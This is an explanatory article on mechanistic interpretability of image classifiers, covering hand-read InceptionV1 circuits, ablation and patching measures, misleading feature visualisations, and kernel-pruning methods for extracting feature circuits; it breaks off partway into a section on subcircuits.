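# Circuit discovery in vision models by neuron, channel and feature: the methods and their limits

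## What a circuit in a vision model is made of

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that does one recognisable job. InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, contains a circuit that detects cars by combining detectors in earlier layers for windows, car bodies and wheels. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network gets from input to answer by examining its internals.

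A classifier can be right for bad reasons, and its accuracy won't show it. It may have learned to recognise an animal by its usual background, or it may name the word on a sticker instead of the object underneath (a typographic attack). *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) lists such shortcuts and attacks among the reasons to look inside vision models. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) expect circuits to help debug failures, audit models for bias and make targeted edits. Whether a circuit can do any of this depends on what it contains, which depends first on the type of network.

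### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a set of maps, or channels, and puts out a new set. A channel is a grid of numbers, and each number records how strongly one pattern is present at one position in the image. Output channel $j$ of layer $l$ is

$$A^{l}_{j} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} w^{l}_{j,i} * A^{l-1}_{i} + b^{l}_{j}$$

Here $A^{l-1}_{i}$ is one of the $C$ input channels and $w^{l}_{j,i}$ is a kernel, a small grid of weights (5 by 5, for instance) that connects input channel $i$ to output channel $j$. The star stands for convolution, in which the layer slides the kernel across the map and, at each position, multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the products. The bias $b^{l}_{j}$ is a constant. Before the next layer, the network usually sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU.

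Let $j$ be the car channel. In *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the research programme on circuits, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that this channel responds to windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. The kernel from the window channel has its positive weights near the top, and the kernel from the wheel channel has them near the bottom. Where a photograph shows windows above wheels, both terms in the formula are large at the same position, so their sum is large too. Negative weights lower the response when a pattern is in the wrong place.

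The formula describes a computation graph, in which nodes compute and edges carry one node's output to another, with channels as the nodes and kernels as the edges. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) draw their diagrams this way in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, though they call the nodes "filters", where a filter is the set of kernels that produces one output channel. Since a kernel applies the same weights at every position, a channel is one detector repeated across the image, and papers in this field often call the whole channel a neuron. Strictly, a neuron is the channel's value at a single position.

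Such graphs get big quickly. A single channel in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and fairly small classifier, depends on 12,864 kernels. A circuit is a subgraph small enough to study, and Olah and colleagues defined it in 2020 as "a set of features, and the weighted edges that go between them". A feature here is a property of the image that the network represents with one neuron or a combination of several. Because the definition includes the weights, a list of the window, body and wheel channels would not be a circuit without the three kernels that place them relative to one another.

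### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the architecture behind language models, can classify images without convolutional layers. Its vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector by multiplying its pixel values by a learned matrix. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 vectors. The model adds a learned code for position to each vector and puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front. The classifier takes only the final vector of the class token as input, so evidence from the patches has to reach that position first.

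Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over all the positions, extracts information from the vector at each one, and takes the weighted sum of the results. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of ordinary neurons) then processes each position separately. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, and its vectors are 768 numbers long.

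Neither kind of block overwrites the vector that it receives. It adds its output to it:

$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_{h} a^{(\ell)}_{h} + m^{(\ell)}$$

In this formula, $r^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ at some position, $a^{(\ell)}_{h}$ is what head $h$ adds, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is what the MLP block adds after taking in $r^{(\ell)}$ together with the outputs of that layer's heads. The running sum $r$ is the residual stream. Textbook descriptions concatenate the outputs of a layer's heads and multiply the result by one matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and adding them all to the stream. After the last layer, the vector is therefore the original embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP block.

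The sum also determines which edges the graph has. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) states that, in language models, a component gets an edge from each component whose output forms part of its input. An output stays in the stream once a block has added it, so every head and MLP block gets an edge from every node before it. The graph for ViT-Base has 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output) and 11,611 edges.

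These edges differ from kernels, which are grids of stored weights between neighbouring layers and can be read directly from the model file. An edge in the residual stream represents one term in a sum. It can skip any number of layers, and what it carries changes with the image. Elhage and colleagues recover something like a fixed weight for an edge by multiplying the output matrix of the earlier component by the input matrix of the later one. This calculation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that the transformer applies before every block and that depends on the whole sum.

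### Which units to count as parts

A researcher also has to decide how finely to divide the network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, mostly for language models, but the trade-offs apply to vision models too.

A model has few layers and blocks, so researchers can run even a slow test on all of them. Such tests show roughly where in the model something happens. But a layer's output mixes many features, so knowing that the zebra evidence passes through layer 7 doesn't show what form it takes there. Attention heads are smaller units, and in a vision transformer they show how information moves between patches. A head's output is still a vector with many dimensions, though, and Mueller and colleagues report that heads almost always have several roles. Heads can also compensate for one another. After a researcher switches one off,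 another may perform part of its function, which makes the first look less important than it was.

Neurons and channels are the finest ready-made units in a network. A program can go through them one at a time, and each gives a single number or map that a person can compare with images. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to two or more unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that when a circuit connects two neurons with five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Studying groups of neurons doesn't obviously help, since $n$ neurons form $2^n$ groups and no group is guaranteed to match a concept.

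The usual remedy is to work with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, such as 0.8 times one neuron's activation plus 0.3 times another's. This approach is based on the idea of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Olah and colleagues thought they saw this in InceptionV1, where the layer after the clean car detector spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) says vision research moved away from single neurons because listing them cannot give a full list of features if there are more features than neurons.

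A layer has infinitely many possible directions, so researchers generally train a second model to find candidates. A common choice is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a long list. These directions are often easier to name than neurons, but they are products of the extra training, so a circuit built from them describes the original network only as well as the second model does.

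The case against neurons looked weaker by the end of 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, one of the *Zoom In* team, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons of InceptionV1, and blames flaws in the architecture and weak visualisation tools. In the original study, almost no neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata puts the share at 99 to 100% with later architectural improvements and the same model size and training data. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis, and it is the only recent one that concerns vision directly. For language models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap,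 2026) reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. That figure covers only what a neuron contributes at a given moment, so the same neuron may still fire on unrelated inputs, which is what "polysemantic" originally meant.

### Interventions, scores and measures

The simplest way to test a part of a circuit is ablation, which means removing a node or an edge, usually by setting its output to zero, and seeing what changes. For example, one might zero the wheel channel and check whether the car channel still responds to cars.

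Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one that the network computes on a different input. Suppose there are two versions of a photograph, one with a zebra and one in which an editing program has painted the zebra out. The researcher runs the network on both and copies the output of one head from the second run into the first. If the score for "zebra" drops, that head was carrying evidence of the zebra. Both tests measure the same kind of quantity, which Mueller and colleagues write as an indirect effect:

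$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

where $m$ is the measured output on image $x$, $z_1$ is the natural value of the part and $z_2$ is the value that the researcher puts in its place. The choice of $z_2$ matters a good deal. A zero wipes out everything that the part was carrying, while a patched value keeps whatever the two images have in common, such as the grass behind the zebra. Chen and colleagues note that circuits which work with patched values in the rest of the network typically fail once those values become zeros.

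Testing every part in this way takes at least one run of the network per part. An attribution score estimates a part's contribution with less computation. It is often the part's activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which one forward and one backward pass can compute for every part at once. If a channel's activation is 2 and the zebra score rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the attribution score is 1, an estimate that zeroing the channel would lower the zebra score by 1. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly between the current activation and zero. Networks are highly nonlinear, so Mueller and colleagues class gradient scores as approximations that do not themselves establish cause and effect.

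Once a method has selected a circuit, researchers report two numbers about it. One is faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone preserves the model's behaviour. If the full model recognises 100 out of 100 zebra photographs and the circuit recognises 97, the loss is three percentage points. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful when this loss stays under a chosen limit. Other papers use different measures; Hamblin and colleagues, for example, correlate a channel's responses before and after pruning, so a circuit that halved every response would still get a perfect score.

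Sparsity describes how small a circuit is, but the figure means little unless the paper says what it is a fraction of. For Hamblin and colleagues, a sparsity of 0.1 means the circuit keeps 10% of the kernels that can influence the target channel. Żukowska and colleagues report the fraction of edges kept in a transformer's graph, and others report the fraction of neurons kept in each layer. These fractions aren't interchangeable. A circuit that keeps 10% of the channels in every layer keeps only about 1% of the kernels, because each kernel connects two channels and is kept only if both channels are.

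### Three questions about a circuit

A method can establish which nodes matter to the output, which nodes affect which other nodes, or which connections suffice for the behaviour. These three findings are easy to confuse.

Suppose that zeroing the wheel channel lowers the network's score for "sports car", and that zeroing the car channel does too. Both channels then affect the output, but the wheel channel might do so through an unexamined road-scene detector rather than through the car channel. Testing whether the wheel channel affects the car channel requires zeroing the first and measuring the second. In a plain stack of layers, if the two channels are in neighbouring layers, any effect must pass through the kernel between them. If they are several layers apart, the measurement combines the effects of every route from one to the other.

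Showing that certain connections suffice requires another experiment, in which researchers keep those kernels, cut all the others, and check that the car channel responds as it did before. Anani and colleagues describe a discovery method as a yes-or-no decision on each component, which may be a node or an edge. A method that selects nodes also keeps every connection between them, whether the behaviour needs it or not, so it does not show whether fewer connections would suffice. More than one set of connections may suffice. In the language model GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that each performed the same task perfectly but shared only 96 edges.

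Żukowska and colleagues argue that circuit research on vision models has mostly identified which nodes matter and has left open how information flows between them.

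## Reading circuits by hand from convolution weights

The first circuits described in a vision model come from the Circuits thread, a series of articles, mostly about InceptionV1, that a team at OpenAI and its collaborators published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. The team worked out what individual channels detect and then read the kernels between them by eye. Because these circuits included the connections between channels, Żukowska and colleagues' complaint about missing information flow doesn't fit them well. The main weakness of the work was that the team had no measure of how much of a channel's behaviour the chosen kernels accounted for.

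### Labels first, then weights

In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah split reading a circuit into two steps, understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The order matters because a reader cannot interpret a weight between two numbered channels until both channels have labels.

To label a channel, the team used feature visualisation, in which a program starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the channel's activation until a pattern emerges. The team also looked at dataset examples, the photographs that activate the channel most. Everything in the synthetic image is there because it raised the activation, which rules out patterns that merely tend to occur alongside the one the channel detects. Photographs show how the channel behaves on ordinary input and may reveal a second kind of object that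 activates it. In Olah's example, photographs alone left it unclear whether a channel detected dog heads, snouts or a type of fur. The visualisation contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as a head. By the time of the talk, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two convolutional layers as a four-dimensional array indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. Fixing both channels leaves a single kernel, which a researcher can draw as a small coloured grid. The paper describes positive weights as excitation and negative weights as inhibition. The researcher picks an output channel, finds the inputs with the largest weights, and draws each kernel beside a visualisation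 of its input channel, which labels the channel as a variable name labels a value in a program.

Some of these weights are calculated from those in the model file rather than read directly. In many branches of InceptionV1, a 1 by 1 convolution reduces the number of channels before a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights to get one readable kernel, and acknowledged that this ignores a ReLU between them.

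### The car detector

The car channel is in mixed4c, a mid-to-late layer of the network. The team labelled it using visualisation and photographs, then read the arrangement of windows above wheels from the kernels of its strong inputs.

Voss and colleagues also checked the arrangement with feature visualisation. For each position in the kernel grid, they treated all the input weights as a direction in the previous layer and visualised that direction. This gave a grid of small pictures, with window-like patterns above wheel-like ones. Unlike drawing three kernels, this method has the advantage of not requiring a choice of input channels. But each picture blends everything that excites the channel at that position, so the method fails where a position responds to several unrelated things.

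Hamblin and colleagues used this circuit to illustrate the limits of hand reading. Explaining the car channel with three kernels ignores all the other kernels that lead into it. It leaves open what justifies choosing those three and how much of the channel's original response would remain if the others were removed. The explanation also goes back only one layer, so the wheel and window channels still need explaining.

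### The curve detectors

The team put far more work into ten channels in an earlier layer, mixed3b. These channels respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) established what these channels do before asking how the network builds them.

For one of the ten, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way, without seeing the activations. Strong activations corresponded to curves, but they are rare, and the channel fires weakly on many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. When the team weighted images by how much they contributed to the channel's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%, which is not an overwhelming majority for a supposed curve detector. The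 team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that make the channel misfire.

The team had some evidence for the labelling errors. A channel's value before its ReLU is a sum over its inputs, so multiplying each weight by the activation it acts on gives the contribution of one input at one position in a particular image. This is exact except for the ReLU that the team ignored when multiplying out the weights. Visualising these contributions revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated. It also counted against the explanation that the channel detects clocks. Many of the photographs that activate the channel most strongly show clocks, but the contributions came from the curved edges. This calculation does track what passes along connections for a given image, though only across one layer.

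Simple line drawings of curves gave the cleanest results, pushing activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. As a curve rotated, one detector's activation fell while the next one's rose. The drawings also showed that the detectors were fragile, since barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

The curve detectors are built up over several layers, starting with Gabor filters in the first, which respond to light and dark stripes at one orientation. Later channels combine these into rough line detectors, then into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and mixed3b combines those into the full curve detectors. Olah and colleagues describe this last step in detail. The kernel from an early curve detector to a full one with the same orientation has positive weights along a curve, with small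 negative or zero weights around them. Each point on the curve adds to the total if the image has a short piece of curve there at the right orientation, so a long arc produces a higher total than a stray fragment. Early detectors for the opposite orientation connect through negative weights along the same curve. This probably helps explain why the full detectors don't respond to curves facing the wrong way, while the early detectors respond to them weakly.

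To test their understanding of the curve circuit, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt it in *Curve Circuits*. They wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the thread in the Alignment Newsletter, puts the size at around 50,000 parameters and says that the author set them without looking at the original network. When tested on drawn curves, the artificial detectors approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. But they were less robust, and Shah notes that they did not cope with varied colours and textures as the originals do.

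This is still unusually strong evidence for a claim about how a network works, because a vague or mistaken account would not have produced a working detector. It shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves. The detector's failure on colours and textures suggests that InceptionV1 doesn't rely on that algorithm alone. Some of the weights that the account leaves out presumably help the network handle colours and textures.

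### Following weights across layers

A kernel connects neighbouring layers, but the interesting relationship is often between channels further apart. Voss and colleagues handled this with what they call expanded weights. If two layers compute $y = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$, the expanded weights from $x$ to $y$ are

$$W_{\text{exp}} = W_2 W_1$$

which is what the connection would be if the ReLU weren't there. In practice the team replaced each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one and took gradients through the network, which gives the same product without anyone having to find the right matrices.

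Multiplying out the weights across layers can reveal a simple pattern. One channel in mixed3b responds to black and white at the centre of its field with colour around it. Its strongest inputs are detectors for black and white on one side and colour on the other, and their arrangement takes some effort to interpret. The expanded weights from one layer further back show the detectors' combined effect, a preference for no colour in the centre.

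Expanded weights can also hide connections, because they leave out the ReLU between layers. Boundary detectors in mixed3b take input from high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. A boundary may have its fine texture on either side, so a boundary detector adds up high-low detectors that face both ways. Suppose a fine-texture channel at some position excites one high-low detector with weight 1 and inhibits its mirror image with weight −1, and the boundary detector adds the two equally. The expanded weight is then 1 − 1 = 0, as though fine texture at that position had no effect. In the real network, the ReLU turns the inhibited detector's negative value into zero before the addition, so the boundary detector receives 1. Voss and colleagues report this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1. They suggest taking the gradient on a particular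 image, or looking for the largest gradient that any image can produce, but leave both for future work.

The alternative is to read one layer at a time, as Olah and colleagues did for dog heads over four layers. They found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, that inhibit each other at each step. A later channel responds to either direction. To test this reading, the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, and Olah reported that the network then misclassified animals facing right. This shows that the detector matters for those animals, but not that the two pathways are the whole circuit. Olah and colleagues also mention more direct routes from eyes, fur and snouts to the later head detectors.

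### Rotated copies

Nobody could read 50,000 parameters one by one and come away with an explanation. The curve circuit was manageable because most of it consists of the same pattern repeated at different angles. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance, after the mathematical property

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

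Here $f(x)$ lists the responses of the ten curve detectors at one point of image $x$. On the left side of the equation, $g$ rotates the image around that point, and on the right side it moves each of the ten responses to the detector for the new orientation. The equation holds only approximately in InceptionV1, partly because the ten detectors leave two large gaps in the range of orientations. Other channels that respond to curves in two directions help fill these gaps.

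The weights have the same symmetry. The connection between an early curve detector and a later one depends mainly on the angle between them. Early detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation, and the layout of the kernel rotates with the pair. If ten early detectors fed ten later ones, there would be 100 kernels but only ten relative angles, and so only ten patterns to understand. Shah estimates that equivariance cuts the work of understanding the curve circuit by a factor of about 50. Convolution already provides the largest reduction of this kind, because a channel applies the same weights at every position.

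The authors found similar families elsewhere, including colour detectors that differ in hue and, in the middle layers, mirror-image pairs. They also caution that a researcher has to find the families first, and that the shared pattern may hide slight differences in one member's wiring. They had selected the curve detectors in their diagrams for clean weights and even spacing.

As a check, they trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. They reported that its accuracy was abysmal, as they had made no effort to tune it, but it still learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. They count this as a successful prediction, which seems fair, though they judged the resemblance by looking at the features.

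Later work supports the general observation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* documented the pattern without proving why it should appear, and *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. If a whole network is equivariant and its parameters are identifiable (roughly, determined by the function it computes), each layer is equivariant too. Researchers have established identifiability for a large class of networks and only conjecture it for others. An ordinary classifier is at best approximately equivariant to rotation, so the theorem describes an idealised version of what the Distill team saw. In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) found on synthetic images that a single matrix can explain how a network's activations change as the images rotate.

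### Labour and unread weights

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. To the worry that reverse-engineering a whole network this way would take too long, they reply that the basics come quickly. They understood roughly what the curve channels did at first glance, and looking at a visualisation and a few photographs takes seconds. This is a good answer for labelling channels, but it doesn't help much with circuits, because a glance at a channel shows what excites it but not how the network builds it.

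Choosing which connections to read is a more serious problem. Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest weights and stopped when the remaining ones became too many to read. They say they don't know how much the many small weights matter, and that polysemantic neurons suggest they could matter a lot. They also tried compressing the weights into a few factors. Two factors, one for high-frequency and one for low-frequency patterns, explain much about a group of high-low frequency detectors. But factors may themselves mix unrelated things, and using a different set for each neuron makes it hard to understand the network as a whole.

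Olah and colleagues anticipated the objection that such research is too qualitative. They replied that the discovery of cells was also qualitative, and that circuits are small enough to make claims about them falsifiable. I think the comparison with cells works for the existence of curve detectors, which anyone can check in several ways. It doesn't help answer questions of degree, such as how much of the car channel's response comes from three kernels. Hamblin and colleagues later addressed such questions by selecting kernels automatically and measuring what the reduced circuit preserves.

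Another option is to train networks with few weights. Voss and colleagues raised this possibility in 2021 but called it speculative whether findings from sparse networks would carry over to ordinary ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) applied the approach to language models, forcing most weights to zero during training. The resulting circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, with a few readable connections between them. However, the sparser models are less capable, and the approach has not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing interpretability. A follow-up, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly replicated the finding that circuits in these models are smaller, though less clearly on one of its three tasks. The main reservation it raises is that these circuits may not reflect how the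 model actually computes its outputs, even when they are interpretable.

### Labels that mislead

The explanation a hand-read circuit gives depends on its channel labels. If the "wheel" channel detects something else, the explanation is wrong even though the kernel weights are the same. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks with false visualisations to test how far one can trust labels from feature visualisation.

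Their first construction works on the last layer of InceptionV1. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. Add a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation. Then build a new unit

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

with $k$ a large constant. On a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualisation $E$ is 0, the second term vanishes, and $A$ equals $D$. The unit detects feathers while its visualisation depicts a doughnut. The authors applied the trick to every unit in the layer, giving each one another unit's picture, and accuracy on ImageNet (a standard set of labelled photographs) fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

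A second construction, which needs no classifier, adds units with a threshold so high that only visualisations exceed it. This is possible because visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, the added units made all 512 visualisations in one layer look nearly identical without changing accuracy.

Nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that the Distill team studied, and Geirhos and colleagues say that such tampering may rarely be plausible, so their check on the unmodified network is more relevant. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a class's visualisation with those produced by photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was near 0 through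 roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. So in most of the network, the activations for a visualisation of "cat" are no closer to those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph are. The check used output units, whose correct labels are known, so it doesn't show how badly visualisations mislead for channels such as the curve detectors, which are only a few layers from the pixels.

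They also proved a general limit. Suppose someone knows the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and both values. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting the unit's response to other images from this information can guarantee a worst-case error below

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

which is what one gets by always guessing the midpoint. The proof works by finding, for any unit, another with the same extremes and very different behaviour in between. It therefore rules out a guarantee, without showing that training tends to produce such deceptive units.

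Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore rather than confirm, and combining it with dataset examples, though they add that someone could manipulate those too. The Distill team had already largely followed this advice for curves. Because the images that excite a neuron most might not be representative, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues also used ordinary photographs, drawn curves and rotation tests. Labels for later channels, such as cars and dog heads, are supported by less evidence. Olah and colleagues say that several of the extra tests take a lot of effort for such abstract features, and they regard visualisation plus photographs as already quite a strong argument, which looks too generous after *Don't trust your eyes*.

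### Networks less tidy than InceptionV1

The thread's third claim was that similar features and circuits form across models. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, but called this evidence anecdotal. These were features in early layers, and the team had not compared the weights connecting them across models. The high-low frequency detectors are evidence against the suspicion that researchers find only what they expect, because, according to Shah, nobody had hypothesised them before the team found them.

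Other networks were harder to read by hand. Olah said in the 2020 talk that some models trained to play Atari games seem largely to lack meaningful features. Shah describes a similar difficulty with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions. CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers who studied it found no San Francisco neuron and no sign of a computation such as "California" plus "city". Polysemantic neurons also make parts of InceptionV1 hard to read. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" these neurons into pure features or to train networks without them, and later researchers pursued unfolding with sparse autoencoders.

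Reading weights never became the usual way to study networks. The interpretability company Goodfire (2026) wrote that researchers had learned much about what networks represent but little about how parameters compute with those representations. It proposed automating the work with a program that splits a language model's parameters into components. Each component carries out a small part of what the model has learned, and the model needs only a small fraction of them at a time.

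## Pruning a network down to the part that computes one feature

Hamblin and colleagues found a way to measure how much of a channel's response a few chosen kernels produce, which reading the weights by eye can't show. Their program deletes kernels from a trained network, runs what is left on a set of images, and compares the target channel's responses with those in the full network. It also traces a circuit back to the pixels.

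### Replacing a search with a ranking

The method starts from a target feature $f$, which can be any direction in a layer's activations. In the experiments it is always a single channel. Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters and $\bar\theta$ the parameters after pruning. The ideal circuit solves

$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\right| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\bar\theta\|_0\le\kappa,\quad \bar\theta_j\in\{\theta_j,0\}$$

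The sum is the total change in the feature's response over $n$ images. The first condition allows at most $\kappa$ nonzero parameters. The second requires each parameter to keep its original value or become zero.

Pruning without retraining is useful for studying a network because any circuit it finds was already there. Engineers who prune a network to reduce the compute it needs usually retrain it between rounds, so that the remaining weights adjust to make up for the missing ones. A retrained circuit might reproduce the car channel very well without showing much about how the original network computes it.

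There are about $4\times10^{43}$ ways to choose 13 kernels out of 12,864, as in the worked example below, so trying every option is impossible. Hamblin and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem. They give every parameter a saliency score, which estimates how much the feature would change if that parameter alone were set to zero, and keep the $\kappa$ parameters with the highest scores. This method assumes that each parameter's importance is independent of which others are removed, but this is often false.

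In the experiments, the "parameters" are whole kernels. Hamblin and colleagues chose them because "Kernels constitute the edges of our desired circuit diagrams". Pruning can remove the kernel between two channels while keeping both channels in the circuit. Most pruning of convolutional networks removes entire filters because that saves the most computing time, but saving time wasn't the goal here. Żukowska and colleagues list this work among vision methods that "remain fundamentally node-based". That description doesn't fit the published experiments, though it would fit filter pruning, which the released code also allows.

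### Three ways to score a kernel

Hamblin and colleagues adapted three scores from work on network compression. The original scores estimate how removing part of a network would affect its overall error, and the adapted versions estimate the effect on the target feature instead.

ActGrad is activation times gradient, computed for each kernel. A kernel produces its own map of values, which the filter adds to the maps from its other kernels. If $a_{h,w}$ is the value at row $h$ and column $w$ of this map, and the map has $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the kernel's score on image $x$ is

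$$S_{\text{ActGrad}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

Because the formula takes absolute values before averaging, a kernel that only inhibits the target, or that raises it in one place and lowers it in another, still gets a high score. In the main experiments, $f(x)$ is the sum of the absolute values in the target channel's map.

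SNIP applies the same idea to the weights. It multiplies each weight in the kernel by the gradient of $f$ with respect to that weight and averages the absolute values.

FORCE is designed to account for the effect of removing many kernels together. A kernel that hardly matters in the full network may matter a lot once most of the others are gone, so FORCE prunes in rounds (ten in these experiments) and recomputes the SNIP scores on the reduced network each time. Hamblin and colleagues describe the drawback as approximating an approximation. Each round is meant to preserve the output of the previous round's circuit, so small errors can accumulate and move the output away from the original feature.

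For a circuit meant to work on many images, the program adds up each kernel's scores over all of them. The main baseline ranks kernels by the size of their weights and ignores the images. However, a kernel with large weights may have little effect on the target if it connects to it only through a later kernel with tiny weights. A gradient accounts for this because backpropagation multiplies it by the later kernel's weights.

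### How much of a feature survives

Hamblin and colleagues tested the scores on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet. They also tested a second AlexNet, which they had trained further with a penalty that pushes kernels towards zero. It is slightly less accurate than the original (53.0% against 56.6%), but many of its kernels are close to zero, which should make small circuits easier to find.

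In each network they picked 60 channels at random, from the third convolutional layer onwards so that every circuit would have several layers. They scored the kernels on 2,000 images, two from each ImageNet class, and extracted circuits at 13 sizes, from 99% down to 0.1% of the kernels that can influence the channel. They measured preservation as the absolute value of the correlation between the channel's original responses to the 2,000 images and the circuit's responses.

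The three gradient-based scores performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in some cases. All three beat ranking by weight size, even in the AlexNet trained to have few large kernels. FORCE's extra rounds brought no clear benefit, so either interactions between kernels matter less than expected or accumulated errors cancel the gain.

The medians hid large differences between channels, so the team next used ActGrad to extract circuits for all 896 channels in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the version trained for sparsity, every channel kept a correlation above 0.99 when half of its kernels were left. With fewer kernels, some channels degraded quickly, while a few still had a high correlation when 0.1% of their kernels were left.

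At such extreme sizes, many circuits no longer connect the pixels to the target, because each kernel is selected on its own score and nothing forces the selected kernels to form a path. In the sparsity-trained AlexNet, 5.7% of circuits had no such path when 1% of the kernels remained, and 80.7% had none at 0.1%. The team counted the correlation of these circuits as zero. Connected circuits may still contain dead ends, which are kernels that receive nothing or lead nowhere. Removing them makes the circuit smaller without changing what it computes.

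### A channel with thirteen kernels

For conv3:56, channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, Hamblin and colleagues found a circuit of only 13 of the 12,864 preceding kernels. Its responses to the 2,000 images correlate highly with the channel's original responses, and it is small enough to show in full in one diagram.

The diagram follows the style of the hand-made ones, with a picture at each channel and a line for each kernel. A line's width shows the kernel's ActGrad score, and its colour shows whether the kernel's weights are positive or negative on average. Hamblin and colleagues ran feature visualisation on the pruned circuit, so each picture shows what the 13 kernels can produce. The pictures in a hand-made diagram come from the full network, so they may show patterns that depend on kernels missing from the diagram.

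The thickest lines suggest a simple account in which the channel checks for a magenta dot at the middle right of its field. Its visualisation in the full network looks far more complicated. Hamblin and colleagues take this as a sign that the visualisation alone would mislead a researcher about what the channel does, which is plausible. But the other 12,851 kernels may contribute details that matter only on a few images, and those details would barely affect a correlation over 2,000 randomly chosen photographs.

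### Terriers and metal cylinders

The scores depend on the images, so the same program can be used to look for the part of a circuit that handles particular images. Hamblin and colleagues call this part a subcircuit, and they used subcircuits to study polysemantic channels.

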